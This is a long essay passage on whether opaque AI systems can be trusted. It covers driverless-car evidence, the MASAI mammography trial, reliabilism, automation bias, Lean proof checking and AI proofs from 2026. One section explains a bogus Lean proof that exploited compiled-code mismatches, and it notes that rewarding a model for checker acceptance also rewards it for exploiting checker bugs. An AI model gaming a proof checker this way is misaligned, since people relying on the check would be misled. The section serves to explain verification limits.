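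Engineers who understand a design can often keep relying on some of the evidence gathered before a change. If an update changes the cabin lighting and they can show that the lighting cannot affect the flight controls, the evidence about the controls is still valid. The FAA therefore asks for at least an assessment of how any modification affects the existing safety case, which may be a short statement that nothing relevant has changed. Such a statement is harder to justify for a neural network, because retraining it to recognise one kind of object can alter how it responds to others.

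Waymo's 271.3 million miles are the combined record of many software releases, with more of the miles coming from recent ones. Waymo says that splitting the data would leave too few miles in each part for useful statistics. The combined record is good evidence that the company has been putting safe cars on the road, but weaker evidence about a brand-new release. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a similar case, in which a development method has produced *n* good systems out of *n* and nothing else is known about it. The probability that the next system will also be good is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 good releases, that is 21/22, or about 95 per cent. Real releases resemble one another more than the formula assumes, so the next one may be more likely to be safe than the formula implies, but it can also inherit faults from earlier ones.

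For this reason Waymo tests each new version of its software against set criteria, rather than approving it on the basis of accumulated miles. It also makes a structured argument, called a safety case, that the remaining risk is reasonable. Some of the evidence comes from simulation. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. As with simulated flights, these results depend on how accurate the simulation is.

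Evidence about injuries builds up quickly after release. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a new release would have to drive some 14 million miles without such a crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no worse. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week and could cover that distance within weeks, but the test would put everyone else on the road at risk if the release were less safe.

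## AI that reads mammograms

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast, and screening programmes offer one every year or two to women without symptoms. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each one, because the second finds some cancers that the first misses. Many countries are short of radiologists, so researchers in Sweden tested whether a neural network could decide which images need a second reader. The network learned from examples, like the one that recognises cyclists for a driverless car. It does not have to be nearly as reliable as flight-control software. In the study, pairs of radiologists working without AI missed about a quarter of the cancers, and a trial can easily measure an error rate that high.

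### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, enrolled 105,934 women at four screening sites. A computer randomly assigned them to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

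Radiologists made every decision to recall a woman for more tests or clear her, but they could see the program's score (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). If the score was 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious spots. Radiologists read the image first without the marks, then with them. They had instructions to recall women whose examinations were in the 1 per cent with the highest risk, unless the alarm was obviously false.

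The researchers showed radiologists the score, hoping "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". A radiologist who knows that cancer is unlikely should recall fewer healthy women, and should look harder when it is likely. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, radiologists found cancer in 1 of every 14 examinations that scored 10, but in only about 1 of every 5,000 that scored 1 to 7.

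| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported that screening with AI found 29 per cent more cancers per woman screened than in the control group, with 44 per cent less reading. The two groups had similar numbers of false alarms. Subtracting the cancers from the recalls leaves 772 in the AI group and 765 in the control group.

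Missed cancers are harder to count because doctors do not take tissue from a woman whose mammogram looks normal, just as police rarely search a car when the drug dog stays silent. The researchers therefore waited two years and counted interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a normal screening and before the next one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The AI group had 12 per cent fewer interval cancers, but the data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20 per cent more, so AI support passed. The trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, describes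 the fall as non-significant.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, was significantly higher with AI support (338 out of 420, or 80.5 per cent) than without it (262 out of 355, or 73.8 per cent). But sensitivity can also rise because screening finds cancers that would never have made anyone ill. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, yet only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Since women were assigned to the groups at random, the control group probably had undetected cancers to match most of the other 65. Some of those would turn up at the next screening, when treatment might be harder, and some might never have caused symptoms.

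Hernström and colleagues provide some reassurance on this point. Of the additional cancers, 53 were invasive. The other 23 had not spread into surrounding tissue, and about half of these were of the highest grade. Cancers of the lowest grade, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

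### What the radiologists knew about the score

Transpara's developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, which included more than 10,000 cancers confirmed by biopsy. Some of these cancers were marked on earlier mammograms where radiologists had overlooked them, so the program could learn to find cancers that people miss. The detailed training data are a trade secret, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a German study of a closely related version.

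The program scores each suspicious region, and the highest score determines the score for the whole examination, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*. A radiologist who saw a 10 therefore knew where the program had found something and how suspicious it was, but not which features of the spot had raised the score. The radiologist could still look at the spot and disagree. If a program relied on a tag in the corner of the picture, as the classifier that recognised horses did, radiologists would soon notice because it would mark the corner. An examination that scored 5 came with no marks, so the radiologist had only the image and a score indicating low risk.

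### The case for relying on results

Patients took aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and psychiatrists still prescribe lithium without fully knowing how it steadies mood. In 2019 the philosopher Alex London used comparisons like these to argue that doctors do not need to know how an accurate diagnostic program works. As Buijsman (2026) summarises the argument in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, medicine often lacks a theory of why its treatments work, and doctors explain their own decisions imperfectly. A hospital that chose a less accurate program because it was easier to explain would leave some patients undiagnosed and send others for needless tests.

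The comparison with drugs suits MASAI well, since the researchers tested the program much as they would a drug. But an aspirin tablet is chemically the same wherever a patient takes it, while Transpara's scores can vary with the X-ray machine, and its makers can replace the program with a new version. MASAI used one version and one make of machine. Lång and colleagues kept the mammograms so they could run later versions on them. This will show whether an update still gives high scores to the known cancers, but not how radiologists would respond to its scores.

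In 2021, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma based the argument on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs, whether or not anyone can explain the process. Under their "computational reliabilism", a doctor is justified in believing that a program has calculated the right dose of chemotherapy because the program is reliable. They accept that this doesn't make the program any less opaque.

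Durán and Buijsman require more than a good test score before they call an algorithm reliable. Durán's indicators of reliability include formal methods, measurements of the algorithm's performance, the competence of experts and the practices of the research field. Buijsman's example is a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a test but would still count as unreliable, because experts know that face shape is not a sign of criminality. Transpara fits expert knowledge better, since it looks for lumps and specks of calcium that radiologists already regard as signs of cancer.

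That criterion requires some knowledge of the mechanism. To reject the face program, an expert must know what it responds to and judge whether that could be connected with crime. Computational reliabilism therefore doesn't require a full explanation of the program, but it doesn't rely on the program's record alone.

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that the ability to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trusting it, and that interpretability, the ability to understand its inner workings, is neither. Shen treats AI as a tool without moral agency, so "trust" means only reliance. A model always produces the same output from the same input if the user also controls any random numbers it uses. Someone who can run it on many cases of the right kind can therefore estimate how it will behave on similar ones.

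To make this precise, Shen asks users to specify a "trust contract", which states the kind of data the model will meet, the tasks it must perform and what counts as success. Evidence about its behaviour comes in "behaviour certificates", such as test results or mathematical proofs. The model's trustworthiness is then a conditional probability:

*P*(the model fulfils the contract | the certificates).

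MASAI fits this scheme quite well. The data were mammograms from Swedish women, the task was to support screening, and success meant at most 20 per cent more interval cancers than with two radiologists. But the result also depended on what radiologists did when they saw Transpara's scores, so running the program on stored images, however often, could not have produced it. Shen's claim is therefore more convincing for judging a program than a clinic that uses one.

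Shen also observes that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and that heart patients who at first keep checking their pulse gradually come to trust their pacemakers. These examples show that the user need not understand the machine. But engineers understand pacemakers and are accountable for them, and Koskinen thinks AI disturbs this arrangement. Shen concedes that interpretability can help when data are scarce or when nobody can fully specify what the model should do.

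The philosopher Sam Baron reached a related conclusion in 2025, arguing that the kinds of trust appropriate for AI do not require explanations, though other kinds may.

### Reliable beliefs that seem unjustified

Philosophers criticized reliabilism long before anyone applied it to neural networks. In 1980 Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman who is a completely reliable clairvoyant on certain subjects but has no evidence that clairvoyance is possible or that he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. Reliabilism seems to imply that this belief is justified. BonJour thought it was irrational, because as far as Norman can tell it is only a hunch.

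Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp is a similar case. A surgeon secretly implants a tiny thermometer and computer in Truetemp's head, and they give him accurate beliefs about the temperature. He has no idea why he keeps thinking about the temperature and never checks whether he is right. He correctly thinks it is 104 degrees, but Lehrer denies that he knows this.

Reliabilists can reply that Norman has good reason to distrust sudden convictions about the President, and that nobody's belief is justified if they ignore such reasons. This reply works fairly well for Norman but less well for Truetemp, since people often have a rough sense of the temperature and he may see no reason for suspicion.

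Neither man can explain why his beliefs are accurate, but the lack of any record of their accuracy seems to matter more. If Truetemp compared his beliefs with a thermometer every day for a month, he would have an excellent reason to believe the next one, even if he never found out about the implant. A radiologist who has read the MASAI results is in the same position as Truetemp after that month. Both stories therefore give good reason not to rely on a system that nobody has checked, but much less reason to reject one because nobody can explain it.

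Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors had not recognised how badly it performed, because they saw its alerts one patient at a time. They had no more evidence that the program was reliable than Norman had in his case, and it was in fact unreliable.

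### Whether the record applies to the next patient

A reliabilist also has to say which process must be reliable, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem. AI-supported reading found 80.5 per cent of cancers across the whole trial group, but a woman with dense breasts wants to know how well it works for women like her. Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and levels of breast density. The gain held for invasive cancers but not for in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

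The trial did not record race or ethnicity, so nobody can use its data to check whether the gain was the same for every racial and ethnic group. This weakens one argument for doing without explanations. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people can detect discrimination from the pattern of a program's results, without understanding the program. Sánchez reports an audit that supports Krishnan. Researchers compared the choices of a widely used American program with how ill 49,618 patients were, and found that it was choosing too few Black patients for extra care. The program used past spending on a patient as a measure of illness, and hospitals spend less on Black patients than on others who are equally ill. But the researchers could find the pattern only because they had data on race.

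The trial provides good evidence for the next woman screened in Malmö, even without an explanation of how the program works. She comes from the population that the researchers sampled, and nothing obvious distinguishes her from the women in the trial. Someone deciding whether to use the program in another country, or with another X-ray machine, has to judge whether the differences matter. Shen describes this as a move from estimation to inference. Knowing how the program works would help with that judgment. A new detector might make the program less accurate if it relied on the fine grain of the image, but would probably matter less if it relied on the shape of a lump.

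Without that knowledge, a health service can run more tests. In late 2026 England launched a larger trial of AI in breast screening. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will include nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million, and The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment has begun. Testing on this scale is a slow and expensive substitute for understanding the program, but it would be needed even with a good explanation, because the explanation would not predict how English radiologists will use the program.

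### The program's accuracy and its users' accuracy

Buijsman's main objection to London, Durán and Jongsma is that a program's accuracy can differ from that of the people who use it. Patients receive the decision a doctor makes after seeing the program's output. If doctors ignore good advice or follow bad advice, a more accurate program may not lead to better decisions.

Several earlier experiments with non-medical tasks support this. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews, then showed them the verdict of a program that was right 86 per cent of the time and let them change their answers. Those who saw the program's verdicts scored 53.9 per cent, slightly below the 55.5 per cent scored by people without it. When people disagreed with the program, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time, though they would have scored far higher by always accepting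 its answer.

Telling people how accurate a program is does not solve the problem. In a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues, participants told that a model was 95 per cent accurate agreed with it 81 per cent of the time, while those told that it was 60 per cent accurate still agreed 75 per cent of the time.

People can also rely on a program too much. Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters given a program that was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those given one that was 75 per cent accurate. They also spent less time on each decision, which suggests that the better program had made them less careful.

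Clinical studies have found both problems. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult cases, and half of the doctors had access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The doctors with the model had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while the model alone scored 92 per cent. The researchers did not establish why doctors using the model scored lower than the model alone. Newer models are much more capable, but that would not guarantee that doctors made use of their ability.

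In another study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced did so 82 and 46 per cent of the time. No real screening program is wrong so often, so the study shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists but doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

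A program can also mislead by failing to mark something. Ten readers from the British screening service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cases that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. The sample was small and deliberately contained many errors. Still, the result is worrying for a scheme like MASAI's, in which a low score indicates to the radiologist that cancer is unlikely.

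MASAI largely answers that worry for the period it covers, because it measured how the program and the radiologists performed together. Some radiologists may well have overlooked cancers in low-scoring images. If so, better detection elsewhere made up for it, since the AI group did not have appreciably more interval cancers. Buijsman accepts that there is no outcome-based argument against using an opaque system if it leads to better results in practice.

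The trial is weaker evidence of how radiologists will behave after years of working with the program. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of its safety could lead people to rely on it too much. Sánchez reports a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who looked for growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, they found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of patients during the three months before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent during the three months after. Other things may have changed between the two periods, so this is only an early sign that doctors lose skill. But if they do, a screening service's performance could change even if nobody updates the software.

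### Whether explanations help

Buijsman thinks good explanations would help people decide when to follow a program, but the evidence is mixed. Many explanation tools show which features of the input most affected the output. In several experiments, such tools hardly improved people's decisions. They also failed to help people predict what the program would do next, so Buijsman concludes that the tools had not really explained the program.

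Explanations designed to make an answer easy to check have done better. In one study, a chatbot helped people solve reasoning puzzles, giving some only the answer and others an explanation as well. People who saw only answers relied on it more, and kept relying on it just as much when its answers got worse. Transpara's marks may be useful for a similar reason, since they show a radiologist where to look, though they do not explain the score.

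Another approach is to tell radiologists when the program is likely to be wrong. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports conference research on a system that indicates how reliable the AI's reading of a mammogram is. Its use was associated with a sensitivity of 93 per cent, and 94.6 per cent of its negative results were correct. In ordinary screening, fewer than 1 woman in 100 has cancer, so even if a program called every mammogram normal, more than 99 per cent of its negative results would be correct. The researchers must have tested a sample with far more cancer, and their figures do not show how the system would perform in a screening programme.

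Buijsman proposes keeping the program's output away from the final decision. In another Swedish study, one radiologist and one AI system read each mammogram independently, and a case went on for further attention if either flagged it. The radiologist did not see the AI's score, so it could not sway the reading. In MASAI, radiologists did see the score and the results were still good, so Buijsman's rule seems a sensible precaution where nobody has run a trial, rather than a requirement everywhere.

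### Whether patients are owed reasons

Some philosophers argue that patients are entitled to reasons even if explanations do not improve accuracy. Chan (2023), whom Buijsman quotes, holds that respecting patients' dignity and autonomy requires doctors to be able to explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment. Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. She argues that people need to know how others reach decisions about them so they can present their case beforehand and challenge mistakes afterwards.

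A woman whom MASAI's radiologists recalled would get the reasons for her diagnosis from the later tests. If a biopsy shows cancer, the doctor can explain the diagnosis from the tissue without mentioning Transpara. Buijsman thinks this is enough, because doctors have to explain the decision and not every tool that helped them reach it.

A harder case is a woman whose mammogram scored 6 and whose cancer appears a year later. She may ask why only one radiologist looked at it. The hospital can tell her that the program rated it as low risk and that women in the AI group had no more missed cancers than other women. That justifies the policy, but nobody can tell her what in her image produced the score. Buijsman gives the example of an insurer whose program pays straightforward claims automatically and passes the rest to an employee, so everyone whose claim fails can get reasons from a person.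 This arrangement doesn't suit screening as well, because the decision may harm a patient who was given good news.

If two radiologists had read her mammogram and missed the cancer, they might have been able to say only that they saw nothing suspicious, so she might not have received a better explanation.

### The dispute over a double standard

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, partly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. People justify what they do by citing their beliefs and aims, as in Dennett's intentional stance, and nobody expects them to describe their neurons. Zerilli and colleagues concluded that people should expect the same kind of justification from an algorithm, rather than an account of its architecture. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that some situations,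 such as automated transport, call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

Some evidence favours treating doctors and AI systems equally. Doctors have limited insight into their own reasoning, and they can be misled by people as well as by machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy about equally in both cases.

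But there are good reasons to ask more of a program. A radiologist's blind spot affects only the images she reads, and a second radiologist may not share it. A program's blind spots affect every clinic that uses the same version, just as three flight computers running the same faulty code make the same mistake. Colleagues can also judge a doctor's stated reasons, as Buijsman notes, but they can't do this when a program gives only a score.

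The evidence of the program's performance is already stronger than the evidence of individual radiologists' performance. One of the 16 radiologists in MASAI read about 700 mammograms a year. At the control group's rate of 5 detected cancers per 1,000 women, that is three or four detected cancers a year, far too few to show whether this radiologist misses a tenth of cancers or a third.

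## Computer-checked proofs

A hospital needs a long record to judge a radiologist or a screening program because it has no quick way to check each reading. For some other tasks, anyone can check an answer without knowing where it came from. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but if a stranger suggests 83 and 97, one multiplication is enough to confirm the answer, regardless of the stranger's methods, motives or past mistakes.

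Mathematicians can check whole proofs in much the same way. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from rules fixed in advance. The program examines only the proof, so the proof's author can be completely opaque. This became important in 2026, when AI systems began to settle famous open problems faster than mathematicians could read the results.

### How Lean checks a proof

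Lean is a programming language in which people write both theorems and their proofs. Every symbol has an exact definition. The whole numbers, for example, start from 0 and an operation S that gives the next number, so 1 is short for S(0) and 2 is short for S(S(0)). Two rules define addition:

*n* + 0 = *n*

*n* + S(*m*) = S(*n* + *m*)

The proof that 1 + 1 = 2 starts by writing the second 1 as S(0). The second rule turns 1 + S(0) into S(1 + 0). The first rule turns that into S(1), which is 2 by definition. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks each step and accepts the proof. It would reject any supposed proof that 1 + 1 = 3, because no series of permitted steps leads to that result.

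A proof can also cover infinitely many cases. The rules include *n* + 0 = *n*, but not 0 + *n* = *n*. Testing the second equation on the first million numbers would not make it certain for the next one, but a proof needs only two steps. The equation holds for 0, since 0 + 0 = 0 by the first equation. If it holds for some number *k*, then 0 + S(*k*) = S(0 + *k*) = S(*k*), so it also holds for the number after *k*. Lean's principle of induction then gives the result for every whole number.

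Hardly anyone writes long proofs at this level of detail. Authors use tactics, which are programs that fill in routine steps. A bug in a tactic does not normally lead to a false theorem, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces.

### What the check leaves open

Users of Lean still rely on the kernel. A bug there could let through an invalid proof, so programmers have written independent kernels that can check the same proof again. Users of comparator, a tool for checking other people's Lean proofs, can add a second kernel called nanoda. According to Lean's documentation, the result is then sound as long as either kernel is correct.

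Users also rely on axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard, including a version of the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians use freely. Authors can add others, and a false one could let them prove anything. Lean also treats a gap in an unfinished proof as an axiom. A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, shows why that list matters. Fermat's theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any whole number *n* greater than 2. The company's researchers wrote a short bogus proof that Lean's editor marked as checked. They used an option that runs a calculation as ordinary compiled code and accepts the answer as an axiom. The compiled code for cutting a piece out of a string of text gave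 a different answer from Lean's own definition. The researchers used the two answers to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from a contradiction. The kernel had not failed, and the list of axioms showed that the proof depended on compiled code. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

Finally, the formal statement has to mean what people think it means. Suppose someone's formal version of Fermat's theorem mistakenly covered only exponents both greater than 2 and less than 2. There are no such exponents, so the statement is true, and the kernel would rightly accept a one-line proof. Software can compare one formal statement with another. The documentation for Axiom Math's *verify proof* gives the example of a tool that rejects a proof of 1 = 1 because the user had asked for 2 = 2. But a person still has to compare the formal statement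 with the theorem they had in mind, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out when OpenAI announced ten AI proofs in August. The mistake in Boeing's MCAS was likewise in the specification.

The kernel also cannot check whether a theorem is new. SiliconANGLE reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, when the model had found solutions that other people had already published.

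How much checking a proof needs depends partly on who wrote it. Lean's reference manual says that the editor's tick marks are enough for everyday work if whoever wrote any imported material is honest. For a proof that may be malicious, it recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes out the theorem, and comparator builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, then confirms that it proves exactly that theorem. The manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

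An AI model can produce a misleading proof without intending to deceive. If developers reward a model whenever the checker accepts its proof, they also reward it for exploiting a bug in the checker. Von Osten made a similar mistake when he gave Clever Hans carrots for correct totals.

### The four-colour theorem

Philosophers were arguing about computer proofs long before AI could write them. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. They then used a computer to show that none of them could occur in such a map, so no such map exists. The calculations took over a thousand hours, and nobody could have repeated them by hand.

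The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, that is, go through all of it and see that it worked. With the four-colour theorem, they had to believe that a machine had run a program and got a particular result. Tymoczko concluded that accepting the theorem meant changing what "proof" meant and letting something like experiment into mathematics.

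Tymoczko imagined a group of Martian mathematicians that included a genius called Simon. Simon proves many theorems that the others can follow, then begins to announce results whose proofs are too long for them to follow. They come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. People have better evidence that computers are reliable than the Martians have that Simon is, but Tymoczko thought both cases involved accepting a theorem on authority.

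Paul Teller, another philosopher, replied in 1980 that surveying is a way of checking that something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. On this view, Appel and Haken changed how mathematicians check proofs but not what a proof is. Teller seems right, but Tymoczko still has a point about how people know the theorem. Their confidence in it depends partly on how reliable computers have been, just as an engineer's confidence in a lift depends on how reliable its relays have been.

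Proof checkers have since reduced how much people have to accept on authority. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in a checker called Coq. Mathematicians then had to rely only on a general kernel that had checked many other theorems, rather than on programs written specially for this one. An AI model that produces proofs nobody can follow is a lot like Simon, but if the Martians could have run every proof through a kernel, they would not have needed to take Simon's word.

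### The AI proofs of 2026

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about puzzles with many unknowns, each of which can take one of *k* values. Each constraint links two unknowns, and for any value of one, exactly one value of the other satisfies the constraint. If all the constraints can hold together, a solver can easily find a solution by trying each value for one unknown and following the consequences.

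The difficulty comes when some constraints have to fail. According to the conjecture, for any small fraction *ε* there is a number of values *k* that makes it NP-hard to tell two kinds of puzzle apart. In one kind, some solution satisfies at least 1 − *ε* of the constraints, and in the other, no solution satisfies more than *ε* of them. NP-hard means that a fast method for telling them apart would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems that most experts believe have none.

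OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026. Dor Minzer of MIT, a leading expert on the conjecture, had thought the first rumour of the proof was a joke, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). OpenAI published 372 results that day, including this proof, all produced by an internal model. According to the company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took on average roughly as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service.

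About a third of the results, including the Unique Games proof, came with a Lean version, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. For the rest, mathematicians had to read the proofs themselves, wait for a Lean version or rely on the model's record.

In August, Anthropic used Lean for a theorem that people had already proved, Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles took a year to repair it, with help from Richard Taylor. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of copies of its model Claude translated a simplified version of the argument into Lean in 11 days. The result has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

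Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote none of the new Lean code except the one-line statement of the theorem, although Claude built on existing libraries and adapted 106 files from earlier projects. Claude made many mistakes. On the third day, one agent planned part of the proof around a false claim about the coefficients of certain series, until another agent corrected it. Several intermediate statements were false as first written. Such mistakes waste time but do not make the final theorem less certain, because the kernel does not accept proofs of false statements.

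Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, was leading a human effort to formalise the theorem. He ran comparator on the finished proof, without having to read its 13 million lines, and reported that "it checks out". In its final check, Anthropic confirmed that the proof used only the three standard axioms and that its statement matched the one in Lean's main mathematics library. That statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a reader can compare it with Fermat's own claim in a minute. A formal statement of the Unique Games Conjecture takes more care to check because it also has to define what it means for a problem to be NP-hard.

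In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which includes a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026).

### Knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why

The day after OpenAI's release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that almost nobody yet understood any of the proofs. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for many years. She found the paper impossible to read without help from AI, and had to ask one of OpenAI's models to piece together a key claim from remarks scattered through the text. The proof used a new construction she called "some alien craziness", though she thought there might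 be another proof with a more natural construction.

Moshkovitz also complained that the paper cited earlier methods without explaining why they worked here despite results that seemed to rule them out. The Lean version establishes that they work, but it doesn't identify which step gets round the obstacle, which a mathematician would need to know to judge whether the same idea could solve another problem. Certainty about a theorem covers only what it states, but understanding its proof also helps with questions nobody has yet asked, much as knowing a lift's control rule helps an engineer predict how it will respond to a new combination of calls.

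Mathematicians understood the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem decades before there was a formal version. In his blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard wrote that mathematically the formal proof "tells us essentially nothing". He was already 99.9 per cent sure that the theorem was proved, and Claude had followed the published argument. He was excited because the same methods could check new research and expose papers that depend on results "known to the experts" but never written down. Buzzard's own project also includes a document for exploring a modern version of the proof, and he did not expect Anthropic to produce one.

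Neither company treats a formal proof as a substitute for an explanation. Anthropic says formal proof should not replace an account people can understand, though it may be the only way for mathematicians to keep up with AI. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding the major results.

### A conference that asks authors to explain themselves

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. The organisers worried about a flood of papers and about speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own work.

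For the 2027 conference, each paper must therefore come with a video in which one of its authors explains it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes on the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides, but one of them must appear on screen and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, whatever its technical merits.

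The organisers also publish every submission under its authors' names and limit each author to five. Under STOC's call for papers, every author must be human and takes responsibility for the work. These rules make authors answerable for their papers, much as a doctor is answerable for a diagnosis. Submissions still exceeded the 1,200 to 1,600 that the organisers had expected. STOC's public list has 1,665, about twice as many as each of the two previous conferences, which had about 800.

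A video is weaker evidence of understanding than a conversation. An author could rehearse a talk that AI had largely written, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask why an obvious shortcut fails. But the effort of preparing half an hour of clear explanation should at least discourage people from submitting papers they have hardly read.

### Tasks without a complete check

Proofs are unusual because an easy check can fully establish whether they are correct. By contrast, a guide dog's owner has no separate way to confirm that the road is clear before stepping off the kerb. Police can check a drug dog's alert by searching the car, but the search is the intrusion that the alert is supposed to justify, and they rarely discover the drugs that a dog has missed. In the MASAI trial, researchers had to wait two years to count the cancers that radiologists had missed, and even then they could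 not tell which of the cancers found would never have caused harm.

Much of the work that people give AI agents is also hard to check. If a company asks an agent to write a program that pays its invoices, Lean could confirm that the program meets a formal specification. But somebody would have to write the specification, and if they forgot about duplicate invoices, a program that met it might still pay the same bill twice. Tests are easier to write, but they cover only some of the possible inputs. For a request such as "negotiate a fair price with this supplier", nobody knows how to write a complete specification.

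A proof that the kernel rejects does no harm, because a mathematician can discard it. But an agent with permission to send emails or delete files may do damage before anyone checks its work.

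## Treating AI systems like working animals

Because a bite can't be undone, the handler of a military assault dog has to judge before releasing it whether it might attack the wrong person, and does so without knowing how its brain works. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) proposes that people who work with opaque, autonomous AI systems in medicine or war should see themselves as handlers too. They should get to know a system while it is still in training, decide when it is safe to let it act, and take responsibility for what it does.

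Wood defines AI as the capacity to adapt to an environment despite insufficient knowledge and resources. Any system that does this will sometimes surprise people, so he thinks treating one as a tool like a hammer is risky and perhaps negligent. Most of his examples are military, because soldiers have the least time to ask for help.

### Four dimensions of trust

Wood takes his account of trust from the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who studied what people mean when they call someone trustworthy. In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (2023), they report expecting to find two kinds of trust, one in an agent's abilities and one in its character. They gave participants 62 words and phrases, such as "skilled" and "honest", and asked which kind of trust each was closer to. The answers fell into four groups, which Malle and Ullman labelled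 reliable, capable, sincere and ethical.

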